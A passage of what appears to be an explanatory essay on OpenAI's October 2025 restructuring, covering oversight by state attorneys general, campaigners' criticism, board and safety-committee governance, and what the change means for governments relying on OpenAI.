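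OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* describes 18 months of negotiation beforehand, involving two state attorneys general. The new structure lets OpenAI sell shares to the public. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, points out that the plan would have left the nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety. The campaigners expect the attorneys general to act if OpenAI breaks its agreements with their offices, and Delaware's attorney general has said her office is "not shy" about going to court.

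This meets part of Matthan's objection, since officials outside the company now have commitments they can enforce. It does less about the weakness that the crisis exposed, because staff could still threaten to leave if the directors fired a popular chief executive again. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, discusses whether the safety committee will use its considerable powers and the fact that the nonprofit and the company have almost the same directors.

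The restructuring affects how safe it is to follow the advice D'Monte reported from Nadella, but not D'Monte's argument about chips. A company that can raise money more easily is less likely to fail its customers for lack of funds. However, a government that rents its AI from OpenAI still has no vote on who runs the company.
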